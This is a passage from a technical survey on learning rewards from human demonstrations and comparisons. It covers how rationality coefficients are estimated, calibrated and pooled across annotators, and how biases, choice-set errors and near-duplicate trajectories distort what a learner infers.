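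In the earlier example, a person demonstrates A 60 times out of 100 and prefers it in 90 comparisons out of 100. If $\beta_C$ is 1, any $\beta_D$ between 0 and the true value of 0.1845 gives a reward gap between 2.20 and 2.25. The predicted share of A in comparisons then stays between 90.0% and 90.5%, so held-out comparisons hardly distinguish these values. Accuracy is an even worse guide. With any positive gap, the model predicts that the person will choose A, which is right in 90% of comparisons even at $\beta_D = 3$, where the estimated gap is only 0.30. The log-likelihood of held-out demonstrations and comparisons together favours 0.1845, because only that value reproduces both error rates. When the two sources have no reward differences in common, even this score cannot determine the ratio of $\beta_D$ to $\beta_C$.

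### Calibration with a known reward

Calibration turns the problem round. Ghosal and colleagues give a person a reward function $r'$ that the learner already knows, such as a number of points for each colour of tile, and collect feedback that follows it. The term for this is *calibration feedback*. Since the reward is known, the only unknown in the choice model is $\beta$, and the learner picks the value that makes the person's choices most probable. For comparisons, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

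$$\sum_i r'(c_i) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_i}[r'(c)]$$

The left side is the total reward of the person's choices, and the right side is the total that the model predicts. The predicted total rises with $\beta$, so a simple search finds the solution. If a driver answers 20 questions with a reward gap of one point each and gets 15 right, the estimate is $\ln(15/5) = 1.10$. The estimate is infinite if she gets all 20 right and negative if she gets fewer than 10 right. Demonstrations modelled one action at a time still require a search over only one number, but they take more computation because soft Q-values also depend on $\beta$, so the learner has to plan again for each candidate value.

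Ghosal and colleagues used four random calibration rewards and asked for feedback five times on each. With simulated people, the mean error in the fitted coefficient was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. They describe these estimates as highly accurate.

How accurate that is depends on the size of the true coefficient. The standard error of $\beta$ after $n$ comparisons with a gap of $g$ is about

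$$\frac{1}{g\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. As a fraction of $\beta$, this is smallest when the coefficient times the gap is about 2.4, and with 20 comparisons it is still 34%. Getting it down to 6% would take about 630 comparisons. The reported 0.06 therefore makes more sense as an absolute error for a small coefficient. For example, 20 comparisons with a gap of 6 and a true coefficient of 0.1 would give a typical error of 0.06, which is 60% of the coefficient. Even so, regret with the fitted coefficients was almost the same as with the true ones, so reward learning in these grid worlds evidently did not need a precise estimate.

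The formula also shows how to choose calibration questions. With a coefficient of 0.1845, the best gap is about 13 points, and questions with a one-point gap would give almost no information about it. But at the best gap, a person answers all 20 questions correctly about 18% of the time, which makes the estimate infinite. A practical procedure therefore needs a prior or an upper limit on the estimate. It could start with a few questions of varying difficulty to find a useful range.

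Ghosal and colleagues also tried calibration on seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls slip so that demonstrations would be difficult. To test each reward function, they fitted the coefficients on the other four, then used them to try to learn the fifth from the person's feedback. Fitted coefficients gave better results than the default of 1 when learning from demonstrations and were no worse when learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

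In this study, however, the researchers also assigned the reward function they were trying to recover. The results therefore show that a coefficient carries over from one assigned goal to another, but they don't show whether it carries over to a person's own goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a calibration reward, or get someone to adopt it as their goal. That assumption may fail if the person misremembers the points or cares less about them than about getting home on time.

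The relative coefficient should be more robust to some of these problems. If a driver is twice as careful about her own goals as about assigned ones, in both demonstrations and comparisons, then calibration on assigned goals gives half the right value for each coefficient but the right ratio. The ratio will be wrong if the type of goal affects demonstrations and comparisons differently. For instance, she may know the way to her office by heart but have to work out an unfamiliar route when demonstrating an assigned goal.

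### Joint estimation with an unknown reward

Ghosal and colleagues mention that a learner could skip calibration by averaging over the unknown reward. It would start from a joint posterior over the reward weights and both coefficients. Writing $D$ for the demonstrations and $C$ for the comparisons, this is

$$P(\theta,\beta_D,\beta_C \mid D,C) \propto P(D\mid\theta,\beta_D)\,P(C\mid\theta,\beta_C)\,P(\theta)\,P(\beta_D)\,P(\beta_C)$$

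To estimate the coefficients, the learner sums or integrates this over $\theta$. To estimate the reward, it integrates over the coefficients instead:

$$P(\theta\mid D,C)\propto P(\theta)\int P(D\mid\theta,\beta_D)P(\beta_D)\,d\beta_D\int P(C\mid\theta,\beta_C)P(\beta_C)\,d\beta_C$$

This operation is called *marginalising*. Each integral has to cover all the data from its source at once. Integrating separately for each answer would mean assuming that the person draws a new coefficient every time, so a long record of consistent answers would provide no information about how reliable the next one is.

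Priors strongly affect the estimates because the data determine only products of coefficients and rewards. If the data consist only of comparisons, and 90% of them favour A, enough comparisons make $\beta_C\, g = 2.20$ practically certain. Suppose the logarithms of $\beta_C$ and $g$ have independent normal priors centred on 0, so that 1 is the typical value of each. If the priors are equally wide, the best estimate splits the product evenly, and both values are 1.48. If the prior on $\log\beta_C$ is half as wide as the prior on $\log g$, the estimates are 1.17 for $\beta_C$ and 1.88 for $g$. More data of the same kind would not change this split.

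Adding the demonstrations, 60% of which choose A, determines the ratio of $\beta_D$ to $\beta_C$. With equally wide priors on $\beta_D$, $\beta_C$ and the gap, the estimates are 0.42, 2.28 and 0.96, while the true values are 0.1845, 1 and 2.20. The priors make both coefficients too large and the gap too small, each by a factor of about 2.3, but the ratio of the coefficients is exactly right. In this example, any prior that permits the right ratio would eventually recover it.

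Joint estimation is also useful when the data cannot determine the ratio. In the earlier example with time and calm, the driver valued the two equally, but an app with both coefficients set to 1 learned that a unit of time was worth 0.18 units of calm. Joint estimation with the same log-normal priors gives 0.43. This is still wrong, but if each prior has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the one-standard-deviation range is 0.16 to 1.17, which includes the true value of 1. The learner is therefore no longer falsely certain of 0.18. The width of the range comes entirely from the priors.

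*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) tested the idea with demonstrations alone. Simulated people steered a robot through grids with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The learner paired each of up to 20 lists of preferences with six temperatures from 0.01 to 10, equivalent to coefficients from 100 down to 0.1. It gave every pair the same initial probability and updated the probabilities after each demonstration. It then summed them over preferences to estimate the temperature, or over temperatures to estimate the preferences.

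After 20 demonstrations, joint estimation recovered both the temperature and the preferences more accurately than a learner that estimated one while fixing the other at a wrong value. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report errors about two orders of magnitude smaller on average. The baseline was weak, because they deliberately took the wrong temperature from a different level of expertise, such as a novice's temperature for an expert. Joint estimation could identify novices but could not distinguish a coefficient of 0.2 from one of 0.1, since both make choices look almost random. Its estimates improved with 40 demonstrations. They were worse when the short list of candidate values did not include the true ones, and worsened further as the candidates moved away from the true values. To address this, the researchers also developed a version that searches a fine grid of values, which requires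 more computation.

One can avoid computing the full posterior by setting $\beta_C$ to 1 and finding the reward and the $\beta_D$ that together maximise the likelihood. This takes less computation and adds only one parameter to ordinary training. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) does the equivalent for several trainers who share one set of values, learning the ratios between their coefficients without calibration data. Such ratios are identifiable without a calibration reward when the people or sources being compared make choices that depend on the same rewards. The statement in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the coefficient is not identifiable without a calibration reward is true only of its absolute value.

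Estimating $\beta_D$ instead of fixing it can also hide flaws in the reward model. If the model lacks a relevant feature, such as the weather, the estimate can fall, and the learner then treats the demonstrations as noisy and gives them less weight. Those demonstrations may be the only evidence that the model is incomplete.

### Several feedback types in a neural network

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large reward models. Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, uses *variational inference*, which approximates the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. One neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and a second estimates Q-values. Training adjusts both networks to fit demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, while a penalty keeps the rewards close to the prior. On the grid worlds, MAVRL took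 about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a method that samples from the posterior.

Each feedback type has its own likelihood and its own noise parameters. Baur and colleagues suggest that MAVRL could infer these parameters, but in their experiments they fixed them at the values used to generate the simulated feedback. In the grid worlds, $\beta_D$ was 10, applied to optimal Q-values, and $\beta_C$ was 5, applied to the average reward per step of 10-step segments. The main results therefore show how well MAVRL combines sources when the coefficients are correct, but not whether it can estimate them.

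Baur and colleagues also tested a much noisier simulated person without changing the model's assumptions. They lowered either the true $\beta_D$ from 10 to 0.1 or the true $\beta_C$ from 5 to 0.01. With all four feedback types available, performance in two grid worlds stayed at 90% of its original level when the comparisons were noisy. When the demonstrations were noisy, it fell to 38% in one world and 50% in the other. The difference may arise because MAVRL's averaged objective gives extra weight to a lone demonstration.

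The test does not separate the effect of a wrong coefficient from the effect of noisy data. Comparisons at a coefficient of 0.01 are almost random, so even a learner given the true value would learn almost nothing from them. Training on the same data with the correct coefficients would show how much of the loss a better estimate could prevent.

### The relative scale parameter in economics

Transport economists faced the problem of two coefficients decades earlier, when they combined records of real trips (*revealed preference* data) with survey answers (*stated preference* data). The records showed what people really did, and the surveys could cover trains that did not exist yet. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa published a method for combining the two in 1990. *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) applied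 it to travel between cities. Hensher, Bradley and others developed it further.

The central quantity is the *relative scale parameter*, which is the relative coefficient $\beta_D/\beta_C$ with trips as the demonstrations. One way to estimate it has three steps. The analyst first estimates the reward weights from the survey answers, with their coefficient fixed at 1, and then uses these weights to score every option in the trip data. Finally, the analyst fits a choice model to the trips with the score as its only variable. The coefficient on the score is the estimate of the relative scale parameter.

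The last step is the same as calibration, except that the reward comes from the person's own survey answers instead of an experimenter. Nobody has to adopt an assigned reward, but the survey has to cover what mattered in the trips. This step also treats the survey weights as exact. Errors in the weights weaken the relationship between the scores and the trips, which tends to bias the relative scale downwards. Estimating the weights and the scale together avoids this.

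For simultaneous estimation, many analysts used software for nested logit, a model that allows groups of options to have different scales, and entered the two datasets as separate groups within one large choice. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, argue that this "trick" introduces biases and compare it with a more flexible model that also accounts for repeated choices by the same person. One respondent's answers to several survey questions are not independent pieces of evidence, and the same is true of one annotator's labels in reward learning.

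A relative scale is meaningful only if the two datasets reflect the same preferences. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, point out that the unit of reward in a fitted choice model is inversely related to the variance of the errors. The same preferences can therefore produce weights of different sizes in two datasets. Their test separates a difference in noise from a difference in preferences in two stages:

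1. Fit a separate model to each dataset, then a joint model with shared weights and a free relative scale. If the separate models fit significantly better, the preferences differ, and the test stops there.
2. Otherwise, fit a joint model with equal scales. If this fits significantly worse than the joint model with a free scale, the datasets differ in noise.

At each stage, the statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. With $d$ shared features, the first stage has $d-1$ degrees of freedom, one for each leftover equation counted earlier, and the second stage has one.

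In the earlier example with two shared features, the products of coefficient and weight for time and calm were 0.4 and 0.4 in the demonstrations, and 2 and 1 in the comparisons, so no single ratio fits both features. Suppose each source has 100 choices between routes that differ by one unit of time and 100 between routes that differ by one unit of calm, and the observed shares match these products. The joint model's estimated ratio is then about 0.25. The first statistic is about 0.7, well below the 5% threshold of 3.84, and the second is about 25. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the sources share the same preferences and differ only in noise. With ten times as much data, the first statistic would be about 7, and the test would detect the difference in preferences.

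When data are scarce, passing the first stage is therefore weak evidence that the sources reflect the same preferences. Failing it does not show which source is closer to what the person wants, or whether the person's reliability varies from feature to feature.

### A coefficient for each annotator

Comparisons often come from many people, and a single $\beta_C$ for all of them can be misleading even if they want the same thing. Suppose half the answers come from an annotator with a coefficient of 0.5 and half from one with a coefficient of 5. The single coefficient that reproduces their combined answers is 2.6 at a reward gap of 0.2, 1.4 at a gap of 1 and 0.8 at a gap of 3, so a value that fits hard questions would be too high for easy ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common remedy is to give each annotator their own rationality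 coefficient. Some researchers also let it vary with the context or with the annotator's characteristics.

The difficulty is that many annotators answer only a few questions. An annotator who gets three out of three right would have an infinite coefficient by maximum likelihood. Partial pooling solves this by moving each estimate towards the group average:

$$\log\tilde\beta_k = w_k\log\hat\beta_k + (1-w_k)\,m, \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_k^2}$$

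Here $\hat\beta_k$ is annotator $k$'s own estimate, $s_k$ is the standard error of its logarithm, and $m$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-coefficients across annotators. If $\tau$ is 0.3, the estimate for an annotator with 20 answers at the most informative gap keeps 44% of its difference from the average, and the estimate for one with 200 answers keeps 89%. *PEBS* (2026) applies this kind of shrinkage to a related problem, in which annotators give scores from 0 to 100 but some use only a narrow part of the scale.

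*E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on recognising emotions, assigns each annotator a reliability between 0 and 1 and estimates it together with the item scores. A prior favours annotators who are fairly reliable but not perfect, which keeps estimates based on few answers away from 0 and 1. For example, if the correct answers are known and the prior is worth four right answers and two wrong ones, an annotator who gets three out of three right has an estimated reliability of 78% instead of 100%. With 300 out of 300 right, the estimate rises to 99.3%.

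Other models describe reliability without a coefficient. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a table for each annotator that gives the probability of each label (first better, tie or second better) for each possible true preference. An iterative procedure estimates the true preferences and the tables together. The tables can capture habits that a single coefficient cannot, such as calling too many ties. But they do not depend on the reward gap, so an annotator who is given hard pairs will look careless. The method also requires several people to label the same pairs.

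Some annotators may systematically give reversed answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a signed coefficient for each annotator together with the reward. A positive value means the annotator's answers follow the reward, a value near zero means they are uninformative, and a negative value means they are informative once reversed. The data alone cannot determine the overall sign, so it has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the assumption that most annotators are trying to help.

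All these methods can underestimate the reliability of someone whose preferences differ from the group's. If most drivers value speed and one consistently prefers a calm drive, a model with a shared reward will give her a low or negative coefficient, even though she may answer more carefully than anyone else. The first stage of the Swait–Louviere test could reveal the difference in preferences if her answers were treated as one dataset and everyone else's as another, provided she had answered enough questions.

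### A coefficient for each comparison

The same person may be reliable on one question and not on another. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function of the state, and gives some preliminary results. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further, with a separate coefficient for each comparison:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(t - b_i))}$$

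Here $b_i$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The threshold is $t$, and $k$ sets how sharply the coefficient falls as $b_i$ passes $t$. On the larger of two datasets, $t$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30. With these values, a bias estimate of 0.3 gives a coefficient of 0.95, and an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.05.

That dataset contains about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. Horter and colleagues, who developed the method, built training data in which the biased answer won three comparisons for every one the correct answer won. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to fine-tune a language model. With individual coefficients, the language model answered 67.6% of the test questions correctly, up from 42.4% before fine-tuning. With fixed coefficients between 0.1 and 1, or random ones, it answered less than 2% correctly.

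The Boltzmann model predicts the failure of the fixed coefficients. If the biased answer is preferred in three of four comparisons, the best-fitting reward ranks it higher, and changing a coefficient shared by all four only rescales the gap between the two rewards. With individual coefficients, the correct answer can get the higher reward if the coefficient of the one comparison favoring it is more than three times that of each of the others. Coefficients of 0.95 and 0.05 meet this condition, since their ratio is 19.

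However, these coefficients do not measure a person's reliability in the usual sense, because they depend on which answer the person chose. For a true reward gap of 2, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 87% (coefficient 0.95) and the biased answer a probability of 47.5% (coefficient 0.05). These add up to 134%, so the formula does not model anyone's choices. The coefficients weight answers, like a loss weight, even though they take the place of $\beta$ in the formula.

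An experiment with the smaller dataset, of 205 questions, supports the view that the improvement comes from the judge's knowledge of which answers are biased. When the coefficient depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, not on the chosen answer, 9.4% of the language model's answers were correct, about the same as with a fixed coefficient of 1. That version is a proper choice model, but a positive coefficient shared by both answers cannot overturn a majority. When the coefficient depended only on the chosen answer, 54.6% were correct.

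The method's performance therefore depends on how accurate the judge is. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy after fine-tuning was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed coefficient. For the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point.

### Response time

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. Response time could therefore help to separate the reward gap from the coefficient, which the choices alone cannot do. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, evidence for one option or the other builds up at random around a steady drift, and the person decides when it reaches one of two boundaries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the drift $v$ equal to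 the reward gap. If the noise has unit variance per second and the boundaries are at $a$ and $-a$, the model gives

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Boltzmann rule with a coefficient of $2a$. A person with wide boundaries waits for more evidence and so makes fewer mistakes. If each choice of the better option scores 1 and each choice of the worse one scores −1, the average score is $\tanh(av)$. Dividing it by the average time gives $v/a$. The choices therefore determine $av$, and combining them with the times determines $v/a$, which is enough to find both $a$ and $v$.

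Suppose two drivers each pick the calm route 90% of the time, but one takes one second on average and the other takes four. Their choices alone would not distinguish them. Using their response times as well, the model estimates a reward gap of 0.94 and a coefficient of 2.3 for the quick driver, and a gap of 0.47 and a coefficient of 4.7 for the slow driver. By these estimates, the slow driver cares half as much about calm but chooses twice as carefully.

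This calculation settles the problem of scale by assuming that the noise per second is the same for both drivers and that the drift equals the reward gap. If the slow driver simply thinks more slowly, the conclusion is wrong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* fixes the boundaries at one half for everyone, which sets the coefficient to 1. The response times then help to learn the reward but give no information about differences in reliability.

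Other methods rely less on an exact model of timing. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training loss that prevents small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is, without modelling their full distribution. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) can use any of three distributions to link response time to the difference in value. These methods also aim to learn rewards, but better knowledge of the differences in value would make it easier to estimate a coefficient from the error rate.

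When people compare long texts, they spend most of their time reading, and a quick answer may come from someone who skipped to the end. A model that ignores this would wrongly infer a strong preference from the quick answer. The time a demonstration takes is even harder to interpret, since a slow drive to the office may be due to traffic.

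## Demonstrators and comparers who are not Boltzmann-rational

Most of the people in the examples so far made errors that followed the Boltzmann rule, becoming rarer as the difference in reward between options grew and favouring no particular kind of option. Real errors are often systematic, because people overlook some features, plan only a few steps ahead or hold false beliefs about the world. A learner can still fit a rationality coefficient to these people's choices.

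### The closest Boltzmann chooser

Suppose a learner calibrates on a known reward function $r'$ and has unlimited data. Let $\pi(c)$ be the probability that the person actually chooses option $c$, and $P_\beta(c)$ the probability under the Boltzmann model. As Ghosal and colleagues explain, the fitted coefficient is the one that brings the model closest to the behaviour:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_c \pi(c)\log\frac{\pi(c)}{P_\beta(c)}$$

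The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the person. When the coefficient is fitted to choices among listed options, the model's average reward matches the person's, as in ordinary calibration. The fitted coefficient therefore reflects only how much reward the person loses on average. A driver who errs at random and one who always errs in favour of motorways can have the same coefficient.

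For example, suppose a driver values a unit of time and a unit of calm equally, at 1 each, but tends to overlook calm while driving. Half her choices are between routes that differ by one unit of time, and half are between routes that differ by one unit of calm. She takes the faster route 88% of the time but the calmer one only 60% of the time, which matches a Boltzmann model where coefficient times weight is 2 for time and 0.4 for calm. Calibration on a known reward with equal weights gives a coefficient of 1.04, because a Boltzmann chooser with that coefficient is right as often as she is, 74% of the time. When the app then uses 1.04 to learn her own reward, it infers weights of 1.91 for time and 0.38 for calm. The inferred weight for time would be five times the weight for calm at any coefficient.

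The fitted coefficient does help once there is a second source. Suppose she also answers the same number of comparisons about the same kinds of pairs, without bias and with a coefficient of 2. If the app uses 2 for the trips as well, it estimates that she values time 1.9 times as highly as calm. With the fitted 1.04, the ratio falls to 1.6. The lower coefficient gives the biased trips less weight, but they still pull the estimate in the wrong direction.

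If most of the data share a bias, the rest may not offset it. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, with a fixed rationality coefficient of 1, the language model gave the correct answer 47.9% of the time when biased and correct labels were equally common, but almost never when biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one.

The Boltzmann chooser that best fits the data can contradict the data's average tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d, in which people prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%. These preferences form a cycle, which no reward function can reproduce. The log-odds favour a and b on average across the pairs that compare a or b with c or d, but the best-fitting reward function gives a and b a lower average reward than c and d.

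### Short-sightedness, extremes and optimism

Ghosal and colleagues tested fitted coefficients on simulated people with three biases. Short-sighted people discount later rewards too steeply. People who attend to extremes judge a plan largely by its single best moment instead of its total reward. Optimists overestimate the probability of good outcomes, and pessimists overestimate the probability of bad ones. Each simulated person chose by applying the Boltzmann rule, with a coefficient of 1, to these distorted values. The researchers compared a learner that used a default coefficient of 1, one that used a coefficient fitted by calibration, and one that knew the exact bias.

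For demonstrations, fitting the coefficient lowered regret when the simulated people were either short-sighted or attentive to extremes, though regret often stayed well above that of a learner that knew the bias. When people had both of these biases, regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the true bias model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so fitting beat the default here, but it may not have done worse than the true model. Fitting made no difference when people were optimistic.

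Fitting helped even though the default of 1 matched the simulated people's own noise, because some biases look like noise. If one road is better than another by the same amount at every future step, the gap in value is ten times that amount at a discount factor of 0.9 and twice that amount at 0.5. A short-sighted person with a coefficient of 1 then behaves exactly like a far-sighted one with a coefficient of 0.2. But suppose one road is better by 1 now and worse by 2 two steps later. Its net advantage is $-0.62$ at 0.9 and $+0.5$ at 0.5, so the short-sighted person tends to take the worse road, and a far-sighted model can't reproduce that with any positive coefficient.

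Ghosal and colleagues made two measurements to explain why fitting the coefficient succeeded or failed. They first measured how much the fitted coefficient varied across reward functions. It varied little under short-sightedness and much more under optimism, so a coefficient calibrated on an optimist may not suit the reward that the learner wants to find. They then fixed the true reward and measured how far the biased behaviour lay from the Boltzmann behaviour for many other rewards. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, the distance was large for every reward. Under extreme short-sightedness, with a discount factor of 0.1, it was small for every reward. Fitting the coefficient failed in both cases because all the rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, which left the learner no basis for choosing among them.

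This account explains failures in which the behaviour gives too little information about the reward. It does not cover the driver who overlooks calm, because one reward function fits her trips perfectly and the others fit worse, yet the one that fits is wrong. A reward function can therefore fit clearly better than the other candidates without capturing what the person wants.

These simulations also differ from the worst case. Short-sightedness is an error about the discount factor and optimism is an error about the dynamics, and Skalse and Abate found that a learner cannot safely make even small errors about either. Their result on discounting covers every model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged. Shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to construct them. At a slightly different one, a remainder is left, which can be arbitrarily large because the terms can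 be. Ghosal and colleagues used four bounded tile rewards, which could not include such terms.

### Biases that spare one source

A false belief about the dynamics makes a demonstrator plan badly, but someone comparing two finished trajectories doesn't need to plan. Suppose a shortcut crosses a bridge that is open half the time. Compared with the long way round, the shortcut is worth 1 to a driver when the bridge is open and $-2$ when it is closed, so it is worth $-0.5$ on average. The driver believes the bridge is open 90% of the time, so she expects the shortcut to be worth 0.7. With a rationality coefficient of 1, she takes it on about two trips out of three.

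An app that knows the true odds, the coefficient and the value of an open bridge can only explain these trips by the value it assigns to a closed bridge. It infers $+0.4$, which would mean that she prefers finding the bridge closed to taking the long way round. Her comparisons don't contain this error. When she is shown a finished trip that ended at a closed bridge and a finished trip by the long way, she prefers the long way 88% of the time at the same coefficient.

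Separate coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons are valuable here. If calibration includes the same bridge, the best non-negative $\beta_D$ is zero, because the driver tends to choose the option with lower true value. The app then ignores her trips but still learns from her comparisons, which it could not do with a single coefficient for both.

Comparisons can also be biased. To simulate short-sighted comparisons, Ghosal and colleagues discounted the later rewards of each trajectory. Even the learner that knew the bias recovered the reward over a narrower range of discount factors than it did with demonstrations, though fitting the coefficient helped substantially within that range. People can also make errors when comparing text. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, most people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible.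 The mistake is in the judgement itself, so presenting people with finished answers does not remove it.

### Options the person never had

A demonstrator may choose sensibly from fewer options than the learner assumes. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee.

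Suppose the robot considers two reward functions, the fraction of coffee kept and the fraction spilled, and assumes that the person could have spilled any amount equally easily. The demonstration then favours "spill" by odds of $\exp(\beta_D/2)$, which is 1.6 when $\beta_D$ is 1 and 148 when it is 10. Lowering the coefficient weakens this wrong conclusion but never reverses it. If the robot instead knew that the person could only spill 75% or all of the coffee, the same 75% spill would favour "keep" by odds of $\exp(\beta_D/4)$.

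The robot usually has to guess the choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that it should err toward a set that is too small. They prove that with a perfectly rational person, a set that is too large can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while with a set containing only some of the real options, the robot at worst learns nothing. Waiting for the person to reveal their limits takes too long. Someone with two options one reward unit apart and a coefficient of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations. Their method therefore generates alternatives that are noisier or simpler than the demonstration, and in a user study it extrapolated people's goals better than the standard approaches.

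In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the opposite advice, to err towards a large choice set. They simulated people who demonstrated routes through grids with lava and always chose the best one available to them. The regret below is relative to a learner given the real choice set, so it can be negative.

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Assumed choice set | Mean regret |
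|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median was zero in every row, so most errors in the choice set did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes. If the person's demonstration happens to be the worst option in the assumed set, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

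The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. If the person could have given the best demonstration, any option the robot wrongly adds is worse than the one they chose, so the extra constraints are true. An oversized set does harm when the person could not have given the best demonstration, as with the coffee carrier. Freedman and colleagues prefer an oversized set mainly because a partly overlapping one is worse still. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice is therefore safer for someone struggling with a joystick, especially if comparisons are also available. Underestimating the demonstrator's options mostly loses information, which the person can supply by choosing between a video of an upright cup and one of a spill, where the robot knows both options.

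### Near-duplicate trajectories

The Boltzmann model treats each trajectory as a separate option, however similar it is to the others, so its predictions can be wrong even when the list of options is correct. If one path passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right, the model gives each a probability of one half. If the list also includes two more paths that are almost identical to the right one and equally good, the probability of the left path drops to a quarter. Changing the coefficient can't correct this, because all four paths have the same reward.

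Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it. With the coefficient included, their model is

$$P(\xi \mid r) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi,\xi')}$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two trajectories' features and shrinks as they move apart. Three near-identical paths then share roughly the weight of one.

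Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 80 people recruited online. Of those who saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Given that share, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of people who see one path on the left and three on the right will choose the left, while LESS predicts 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, this group had only 37 people, so the true share could easily be somewhat below 47.5%.

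The implications of this for reward learning are less clear. Bobu and colleagues argue that the Boltzmann model learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions, where many good alternatives lower the demonstration's probability, and too much from those in sparse regions. But an update depends on the ratio of the demonstration's probabilities under different reward functions. Anything that scales them all equally cancels, so a low probability does not by itself cause a large update.

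To see what remains, sort the trajectories into groups with identical features, with $n_g$ trajectories in group $g$. If the person demonstrates a trajectory from group $k$, the Boltzmann model multiplies the odds of $r_1$ over $r_2$ by

$$\exp\big(\beta(r_1(k)-r_2(k))\big)\times\frac{\sum_g n_g \exp(\beta\, r_2(g))}{\sum_g n_g \exp(\beta\, r_1(g))}$$

In this simplified setting, LESS gives the same formula with every $n_g$ set to 1. Without that substitution, the size of the chosen group cancels from the numerators and appears only in the two sums, with the sizes of all the other groups.

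The claim that the Boltzmann model over-learns from demonstrations in sparse regions holds with two groups of trajectories but can fail with three. Suppose first that there are two groups, $r_1$ gives the chosen group a reward of 1 and the other 0, $r_2$ does the reverse, and $\beta = 1$. LESS multiplies the odds of $r_1$ over $r_2$ by 2.7. The Boltzmann model multiplies them by 5.9 if the other group is nine times as large as the chosen one, but by only 1.25 if the chosen group is nine times as large. Now suppose there are three groups, with one trajectory each in the chosen and third groups and nine in the second. If $r_1$ gives the chosen and second groups 1 and the third 0, and $r_2$ does the reverse, LESS multiplies the odds by 1.99 and the Boltzmann model by only 1.23. The Boltzmann model learns too little from this demonstration, even though it comes from a sparse group. So over-learning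 in sparse regions is a tendency that depends on the rewards the rival reward functions assign to crowded regions.

Results on a robot arm were also mixed. Because nobody can list all possible arm movements, learners estimate the denominator from a sample. With one demonstration and small samples, LESS was more consistent across samples than the Boltzmann model in two of three tasks. When Bobu and colleagues combined all 12 participants' demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Neither result measures accuracy, since the participants' true rewards were unknown.

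Near-duplicate options hardly affect comparisons. A comparison has only two options, and similarity is symmetric, so the correction for similarity cancels. Failing to model near-duplicates therefore changes the influence of demonstrations relative to comparisons, even if both rationality coefficients are right.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A newcomer to a city makes fewer errors over time. Suppose a driver picks the better of two roads on half of her first 50 trips and on 90% of the next 50. If the roads are known to differ by one point, all 100 trips together give a coefficient of 0.85, while the last 50 alone give 2.20. Using 0.85 for every trip gives too much weight to her early choices and too little to her recent ones.

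*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyses what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can find good actions by guessing that the person's most recent action is best. For repeated choices in which the state does not change, the observer's total regret is then at most 1 more than the bound on the person's total regret. The observer cannot learn how the other actions rank, because their ranking does not affect the regret of someone who always takes the best action.

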